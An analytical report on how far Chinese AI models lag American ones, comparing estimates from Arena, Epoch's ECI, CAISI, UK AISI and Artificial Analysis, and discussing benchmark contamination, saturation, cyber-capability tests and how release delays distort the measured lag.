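Newspapers and some research reports give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 compares the two countries' best models on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, which the Index reported as a 2.7% gap.

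That percentage means very little, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6%, although nobody had changed a vote. As with CAISI's points, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and it gives a probability:

chance that a voter prefers the American model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

In a direct comparison, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. Converting this advantage into months requires knowing how fast the best ratings on Arena rise. Many of the questions people ask are easy enough for both models to answer well, so the votes may not reveal a large difference on hard tasks.

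Other estimates of the gap use different tests. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and also called it the lowest on record.

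These figures come from different sources, so combining them does not give a reliable trend. They could be read as showing that the gap shrank from 15% to 3% within about a year or, because Stanford's 2.7% predates Bloomberg's 6%, that it doubled. Bloomberg's own series is more informative because its figures are comparable with each other. It shows Chinese models gaining ground in May and June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Bloomberg's analysts credited with much of the change.

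### The reaction to Kimi K3

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, reports that China had almost caught up became common. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". Two days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said Chinese advances had left the United States facing a major choice about its AI policy. In September, the Associated Press report *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) described China as rapidly catching up with the United States.

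Only a few months earlier, after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had reported the opposite, that Chinese models were losing ground.

Describing Kimi K3's lag as "weeks" was fair on the Artificial Analysis Index, where American models had reached its score about six and a half weeks earlier, but too optimistic on broader measures. Its preliminary ECI score gave a lag of 5.3 months, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models in joint tests of cyber skills. Raschka's figure of 95 days, or 3.1 months, falls between the lags on the two indexes.

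Compared with Moonshot's earlier releases, Kimi K3 shows little improvement in the lag on the ECI. Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind on the day it came out, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 and Kimi K3 was 5.3. Moonshot had made large gains in six months, but American developers had gained about as much.

### October to December 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the top of the Artificial Analysis Index than Kimi K3 had. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on October 23 that it scored 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, from the three leading American companies, all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

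About a week later, Artificial Analysis revised the index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version and ranked twelfth, with no Chinese model in the top ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62. EconoTimes had reported a smaller gap of 11 to 12 points, so the two accounts evidently used different American models or different versions of the index.

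The gap went from 5% to 28% of the leader's score in about six weeks, although Kimi K3.1 Pro had not become worse. American companies had released stronger models, and the new index gave more weight to software engineering, scientific research tasks, difficult reasoning and private tests. 祁 considers the revision reasonable and thinks it may have exposed weaknesses that the older benchmarks missed. That is plausible, given how far GLM-5.2 fell behind on CAISI's private test, but it would mean that the American lead had been larger all along than the old index showed, rather than suddenly growing in November.

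To avoid the problem of changing versions, Raschka used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparisons between models from different years. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on September 1, so Kimi was 93 days behind.

Raschka counts an open model from the day its weights become public. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that was November 4, when the lag was 64 days. The other 29 days passed between that date and Raschka's calculation. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and counting from then gives a lag of 52 days.

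This comparison of open and closed models also serves as an estimate of the gap between the two countries. 祁 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model of any kind on the Artificial Analysis Index, and all the models Raschka compared it with were American. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about three months further behind.

Some forecasts were less favorable to China than Raschka's estimate. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a prediction about the future effect of those pressures, so it does not conflict with the three-month lag measured in December.

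### The shape of the series

The table lists the main estimates of the gap, in months. "US–China" compares the best models from each country, and "open–closed" compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

| Date | Comparison | Yardstick | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US–China | ECI | Epoch AI | 14, the longest |
| January 2025 | Open–closed | Progress Index | Raschka | 4.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
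| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open–closed | ECI | Epoch AI | 3.5 on average |
| January 2023 to December 2025 | US–China | ECI | Epoch AI | 7 on average |
| End of December 2025 | US–China | ECI | Calculated from Epoch AI | More than 8 |
| January to April 2026 | US–China | ECI | Calculated from Epoch AI | Between 5.0 and 9.4 |
| January to May 2026 | Open–closed | ECI | Epoch AI | 4 on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
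| April 2026 | US–China | CAISI's tests | CAISI | About 8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| June 2026 | US–China | CAISI's tests | CAISI | About 6 (GLM-5.2) |
| July 2026 | US–China | ECI | scaling01 | 5.3 (Kimi K3) |
| July 2026 | Open–closed | Progress Index | Raschka | 3.1 (Kimi K3) |
| November 4, 2026 | Open–closed | Progress Index | Raschka | 2.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| December 3, 2026 | Open–closed | Progress Index | Raschka | 3.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

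By these figures, the gap has narrowed unevenly since 2023. On the ECI, almost all of the narrowing happened between May 2024 and July 2025, when China's lag fell from 14 months to about four. The lag then rose to more than nine months by late January 2026. From then until July, it ranged from about five to nine months. CAISI's two estimates from 2026, eight months and six, fall within this range.

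The fairest way to look for a trend is to compare the gap only at its low points, on the days when new Chinese models came out. On the ECI, the gap was about four months in July 2025, then 5.7, 5.0 and 5.3 months for the three Kimi models of 2026. These figures show no narrowing over that year, but no clear widening either, since each could easily be wrong by a month or two.

Raschka's low points for the lag do fall, from 4.3 months for R1 to 3.1 for Kimi K3 and 2.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these are only three models in almost two years, and recent Chinese models have consistently done better on the Progress Index than on the ECI. An ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good test of whether the lag is shrinking. If the score matched that of an American model from late August or September, the lag on the ECI would have fallen to about two months, well below anything in Epoch's series, and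 the case that the lag stays within a stable band would be much weaker.

It is also too early to tell whether the United States pulled further ahead at the end of 2026. The backward-looking lag doesn't show this, because newer American releases don't affect it. Raschka's scores hint that it may have, since the best American score rose by roughly 14 points between June and September and by about 31 between September and December. If that faster pace continues, the next Chinese model will need a much larger improvement than usual just to keep the lag at three months.

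## Why different tests give different gaps

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with benchmark results that put it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on its own benchmarks and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both estimates describe the same model at the same time, so the six-month difference comes from which tests each side chose and how it ran them.

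### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the set in advance, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which results to include in its own report.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held-out, meaning that their questions are not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench. The other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside companies may have seen the semi-private puzzles.

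The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller OpenAI model that CAISI used to compare costs.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
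| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall capability, in points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI's results in mathematics and science support DeepSeek's description. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond. But V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity challenges.

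CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. We can convert the difference of 460 points into a ratio of odds:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The gaps on individual benchmarks look smaller than this. On PortBench, for example, scores of 78% and 44% correspond to an odds ratio of only 4.5. One reason is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 10% of the hard half of a test and 90% of the easy half, for a total of 50%. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of solving each task, it would solve 61% of the hard half and 99% of the easy half, for a total of 80%. The odds from those totals differ by a factor of only four.

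### Is CAISI's estimate fair?

The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while the Artificial Analysis Index showed a fairly constant gap.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and American officials have used its findings in political arguments. In July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's joint report with the UK on Kimi K3's cyber skills. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) ("The Kimi panic must stop"), President Trump's adviser David Sacks then said the same report confirmed the American lead, which he credited to light regulation. The report covered only cybersecurity, so it can't support a claim about AI in general.

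There is little sign that politics affected the V4 Pro scores themselves. As with GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of the developer's results. It also used the settings DeepSeek recommended. V4 Pro's weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the public tests. CAISI also reported results that favored the Chinese model, finding that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs. When CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

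People may disagree about whether the gap is growing partly because some measure it in points and others in months. If Chinese models stay eight months behind while American models start to improve twice as fast, the gap in points will double but the lag in months will not change.

A more serious problem is that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. If its tasks happened to suit American models, other researchers couldn't find out. But keeping the questions secret also makes the test useful, because developers can't train on them.

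CAISI weights each domain equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts three times as much as each of the three mathematics tests. No set of weights is obviously correct, but simple averages of the scores in the table above show how much the choice matters.

| Method of averaging | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each domain | 7.7 points | 20.0 points |
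| Equal weight for each benchmark | 4.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Equal weight for each domain, without the held-out tests | 4.0 points | 13.4 points |

These gaps are in percentage points, not CAISI's capability points, and CAISI's own calculation also includes older benchmarks. Changing the method can roughly halve V4 Pro's deficit to Opus 4.6, but doesn't remove it. In the last row, most of the remaining deficit comes from cybersecurity, where CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

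DeepSeek's figure of two months therefore looks too short, while CAISI's figure of eight may be somewhat too long. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in the same week as V4 Pro, was five months behind on the ECI when it came out. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, although that figure depends on a generous rule for ties.

### Public and private tests

The LessWrong analysis similarly found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones.

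It measured the lag on each benchmark separately, which avoids having to put different tests on a common scale. It set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open model to do so. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Limiting the comparison to Chinese open models gave nearly the same results from July 2024 onward.

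Secrecy may not explain all of the difference between public and private tests. The private tests measure different skills, and include all three benchmarks that the analysis classed as reasoning. People who run private tests also often rent open models from outside companies that promise not to keep the questions, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem with PortBench by running V4 Pro itself.

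Some of the private tests were also more exposed to American developers. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, and ARC puzzles have passed through the servers of companies with closed models during testing. If this raised American scores, the true lag on those tests is shorter than the measured one.

### Leaked questions, training for the test, and saturation

Public tests can understate the gap because their questions leak into training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the web, where copies of the questions and answers circulate. A model trained on those copies can score well partly from memory.

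Developers can also raise scores without any leak by training on tasks that resemble a popular test. SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, consists of 489 real problems from 12 well-known public software projects. A model trained to fix many similar problems will get better at such fixes, but may improve much less at rewriting whole programs, which PortBench requires. V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 34 behind on PortBench. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, which would mean the ECI understates the gap.

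However, GPT-5.4 mini scored within three points of V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench, the cyber challenges and both science tests. An American model can therefore also come close to the frontier on public software tests and fall far behind on a private one. OpenAI may also have trained its small model for popular tests, or less capable models may struggle more with long, unfamiliar tasks. In either case, V4 Pro's low PortBench score is weak evidence of contamination on its own. V4 Pro also trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on the cyber challenges, which are public.

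The models appear about equal in mathematics mostly because the tests are saturated, meaning that both models solve nearly all the problems. If V4 Pro solves a kind of problem 97% of the time, a model with 14 times the odds of success solves it 99.8% of the time, so a very large difference in ability adds less than three percentage points to the score. CAISI's three mathematics tests contain 143 problems, and the scores of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 differ by about three problems in total.

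A saturated test can rank the countries in the wrong order. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

The gap is large on harder mathematics. Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some Anthropic models came close to 90%. OpenAI's access to the questions may have helped its own models, but it would not explain Anthropic's scores.

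### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has more independent estimates of the lag than any other subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

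AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically trained novice could do to those that need an expert. It also used a small number of long exercises, in which a model has to complete a series of steps in a simulated computer network without help.

The table compares these results with other estimates of the cyber lag. All the lags run to the Chinese model's release.

| Chinese model | Test | American models at a similar level | Lag |
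|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, long exercise | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long exercise | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
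| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber version of the ECI | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |

Both Chinese models did worse on the long exercise than on the short tasks. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that has the cyber skill may still stall if it can't carry out a long plan. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. To check whether its limit on the length of each attempt mattered, AISI ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 20 times the limit, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

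CAISI agreed with AISI's short-task result for GLM-5.2, finding its cyber skills similar to Opus 4.6's. In the same report, CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall capability about six months behind the frontier, so the model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general. By contrast, cybersecurity had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

A four-month lag can leave a large gap in scores if American models improved a lot in those months. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

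Kimi K3 narrowed this gap only a little. It scored 32.2% on the same benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a 32-step exercise, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable public American models finished it in six and seven.

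These tests of Kimi K3 were preliminary, and the estimate of its overall cyber skill relies on one benchmark of 41 tasks. The evaluators also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the American scores reflect what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets. Scores also depend on the test setup. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report and 21% in CAISI's earlier one.

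Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and almost reached the level of the April models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 on Epoch's cyber scale, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Mythos Preview scored 165. In October, Barry described this as a lag of six to seven months, which included the roughly two months since GLM-5.3's release. AISI measures the lag at release, which would make it four to five months, so the two organizations' results differ less than their headline figures do.

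The scale behind this estimate combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure similar skills, and some models have results on only a few of them. The frontier had also advanced by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 gave very different impressions. Z.ai reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, which would mean no lag. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, compared it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long scenarios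 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

### Which estimates deserve the most weight?

CAISI and the ECI give the best estimates of the gap in general capability. Both cover many subjects, count results whether or not they favor the developer, and include tests hard enough to separate the best models. They also use different benchmarks and weights, so they are unlikely to share all the same errors. Their estimates for the leading Chinese models released between April and July 2026 range from five to eight months. The ECI probably understates the gap if Chinese developers train harder for public tests, and CAISI's figure for V4 Pro depends heavily on three benchmarks. About six months is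 a reasonable single estimate for that period.

The benchmarks that developers choose for their own announcements deserve the least weight. A lag measured in one subject is useful for judging that subject, but a four-month lag in cybersecurity is weak evidence about the gap in mathematics or office work.

For short tasks whose results a person can easily check, the Artificial Analysis Index and Arena votes are better guides to everyday usefulness than FrontierMath, because few people need research-level mathematics. Both suggest a smaller American lead, as do some coding results. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test built on difficult software projects.

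PortBench and similar tests are more informative about longer, unsupervised work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with one attempt each and no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open models struggled even with those. The trial was small, but it suggests that indexes of everyday tasks may make Chinese models look closer to replacing human work than they are.

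Price can matter more than the lag when both models are good enough for a task. On cyber tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, using the developers' advertised prices. The difference was smaller for the more capable GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The Decoder gives the example of Cursor, a coding software company that made its own model much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's by building it on a Chinese open-weight model.

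## Release dates and unreleased models

Analysts who agreed on the tests could still disagree about the lag, because they also have to choose a date for each model. Nearly all published estimates use release dates. They therefore measure the time between American and Chinese releases of equally strong models, which may differ from the time between American and Chinese companies learning to build them.

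If each company keeps its model for some time between finishing it and releasing it, then

true lag = measured lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Release dates understate China's lag when American companies hold finished models longer than Chinese companies do. Suppose a Chinese model comes out four months after an equally capable American one. If the American company had held its model for three months before release and the Chinese company had held its own for one, China was actually six months behind. Equal delays would cancel out, and unequal delays don't affect the trend if they stay constant. But if American companies start waiting two months longer than before and Chinese companies don't, the measured lag falls by two months even though the actual lag hasn't changed.

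### Which date to use

A model can go through at least five stages before the public can use it freely, and companies rarely publish the dates of the early ones. The table gives the known dates for three models.

| Event | OpenAI o3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Internal use | Unknown | February 24, 2026 (early version) | Unknown |
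| Announcement | December 20, 2024 | April 7, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| Limited access | December 20, 2024 (safety testers) | April 7, 2026 (selected partners) | Unknown |
| General release | April 16, 2025 | None (Fable 5 followed on June 9, 2026) | October 23, 2026 |
| Release of weights | None | None | November 4, 2026 |

Epoch AI dates the models in its US–China series by their public release dates. CAISI and Raschka also compare publicly released models, though Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

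The analyst scaling01 made an exception for Mythos Preview and used its announcement date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives two reasons for not using February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model. That early version may not be the one Anthropic later tested and described. Also, nobody knows when other companies' models were available internally, so using an internal date for one model and release dates for all the others would distort the comparison.

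Trackers also have a practical reason to prefer release dates, since they usually can't test a model before it comes out. Epoch AI lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no ECI score.

The release date is the right one to use for some purposes, such as helping a business choose between the American and Chinese models it can buy. But the date of internal use matters more for judging which country could first use a certain level of AI for cyber operations or to speed up its own AI research.

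### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI previewed its o3 reasoning model on December 20, 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). OpenAI was opening the model only to people who would help test its safety, according to Willison's notes from the announcement. OpenAI's charts showed o3 scoring 96.7% on a mathematics competition, compared with 83.3% for its predecessor, o1.

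The general release came 117 days later, on April 16, 2025, with OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (2025). Epoch's table lists both dates, and its US–China analysis uses the April one.

Counting from o3's announcement in December 2024, rather than its release, would add almost four months to several of the 2025 lags. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025, 7.5 months after the release of o3, the first American model at its level, and 11.4 months after o3's announcement. Kimi K2.5, the first Chinese model to pass o3 on the ECI, came out in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.3 months after its announcement. The shortest lag in Epoch's series, about four months in July 2025, would become about seven, because o3 scored higher than the Alibaba model used to measure that lag.

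However, the December date may be too early. Epoch's score belongs to the version that OpenAI released in April, after four more months in which it could improve the model. Some of the December results also required a lot of computing power. On the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, one setting took 1,024 samples per task and used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper setting. The preview proved that OpenAI could get such results, but OpenAI may not yet have had a model that would have matched the April version's score under Epoch's ordinary conditions.

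### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published more dates for Mythos Preview than most companies do for their models. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but decided not to release it generally, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave access to selected organizations that maintain important software, but only for cybersecurity work.

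Anthropic released a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. The two models have almost the same estimated ECI, and Fable 5's release came 105 days after the other model's first internal use.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index. The next table shows how long Moonshot took to reach that level, assuming Mythos Preview would have scored about the same as Fable 5.

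| American event | Until Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale | Until its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview | 7.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
| General release of Fable 5 | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

The longest of these figures is almost twice the shortest. Each measures how long China took to match a particular American model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's backward-looking lag is shorter, at about two months, because it is counted from the later Claude Fable 5.1. The figures also depend on an index that favors Chinese models. On the ECI, Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have reached Fable 5's level yet.

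Kimi K3 is a better example of the backward-looking lag. Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. If they came out on July 27, as Moonshot had promised, the 95 days run from April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was probably also above Kimi K3's level, 16 days earlier. Measuring from that announcement raises Kimi K3's lag from 3.1 months to 3.7, and measuring from the start of Mythos Preview's internal use raises it to 5.0.

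The same correction barely changes the lag on the ECI, because Kimi K3 scores lower there and American companies had already released models close to its score by early March. Counting Mythos Preview from February 24 makes it the next American model above Kimi K3, in place of GPT-5.4 Pro, but lengthens the lag by only nine days. An unreleased model affects the backward-looking lag only if it was the first to reach the follower's level.

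A publicly released model can have capabilities that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states that the model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to trusted partners. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A test of the public product would therefore measure roughly Opus 4.8's cyber skills, even though Anthropic had a much more capable model in limited use.

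### American delays in 2026

Government action and safety concerns both delayed American models in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. This adds less delay if a company would have spent those weeks on its own testing anyway.

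On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The withdrawal doesn't affect a lag measured from the first day of release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Any record based on releases will therefore omit GPT-6.1 Astra, however capable it was.

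Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. If it keeps building better models during the pause, the American lead will be larger than the public record suggests. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which could shrink the true lead because it delays the capability itself.

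The November pause came too late to explain the lags measured up to December 3. Any effect it has will appear when a Chinese model matches a model Anthropic has not released.

### Did held-back models make China look closer?

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the AI race overnight. The analyst scaling01 thought China most likely appeared to have caught up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, due to legal uncertainty about releasing them. The analyst presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training, and thought nobody would have been talking about China catching up if the companies had already released them.

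That is a good explanation for the headlines, which compared Kimi K3 with the best models on sale that day. The same thing happened in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI previewed o3. Because o3 was not yet available, people could compare R1 only with weaker models. In Epoch's later scores, o3 was seven points ahead of R1, or about half a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

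The delay in releasing Fable 5.1 does not explain Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Releasing Fable 5.1 in July would have widened the gap in points, but American models would still have reached Kimi K3's level on the same day in spring. The delay matters more for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its lag is measured from Fable 5.1's release on September 1. If Anthropic already had a finished Fable 5.1 on July 16, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3.7 months behind when its weights came out, rather than 2.1 months.

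Held-back models could therefore account for a good part of the narrowing on the Progress Index. The two corrections would leave Raschka's lag for R1 at 4.3 months, but raise the lag for Kimi K3 from 3.1 to 3.7 months and for Kimi K3.1 Pro from 2.1 to 3.7. The first correction is fairly solid because it uses a public announcement, but the second depends on a guess about when Fable 5.1 was ready.

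The corrected series also understates the earlier lag, because OpenAI must have had o1-preview, the model R1 matched, for some time before releasing it in September 2024. If OpenAI held it for two months, R1's lag was 6.3 months and the series again shows the gap narrowing. Showing that release delays caused the narrowing would require evidence that they grew between 2024 and 2026. The government's actions in June make this plausible, but nobody has published the dates that would prove it. The ECI shows no clear narrowing over the past year, so there is less to explain on that index.

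### Delays on the Chinese side

Chinese developers also have models that the public record misses or dates late. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before the promised date for its weights, and to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before its weights came out. This is not unusual. Alibaba had just announced Qwen 3.8 as another future open-weight release when Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, described using K3 before its weights were available. Mozilla's rankings have a separate category for weights that a company has promised but not released.

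These waits make China look slightly further behind in comparisons of open and closed models. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") that Artificial Analysis said the gap between the best open and closed models would fall from 12 points to three once Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Customers could already use the model, so China's position had improved before the open–closed gap narrowed.

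Comparisons that leave out closed Chinese models can also miss the country's best model. In Epoch's May 2026 table, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus led all Chinese models for about a week in early April. But it scored less than a point above Kimi K2.5, the best open Chinese model, and Epoch's US–China series includes closed models.

Much less is known about how long Chinese companies wait to release finished models. 佘 writes that from late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers released fast, cheap models but no flagships. They may have had nothing better, or may have been holding back stronger models.

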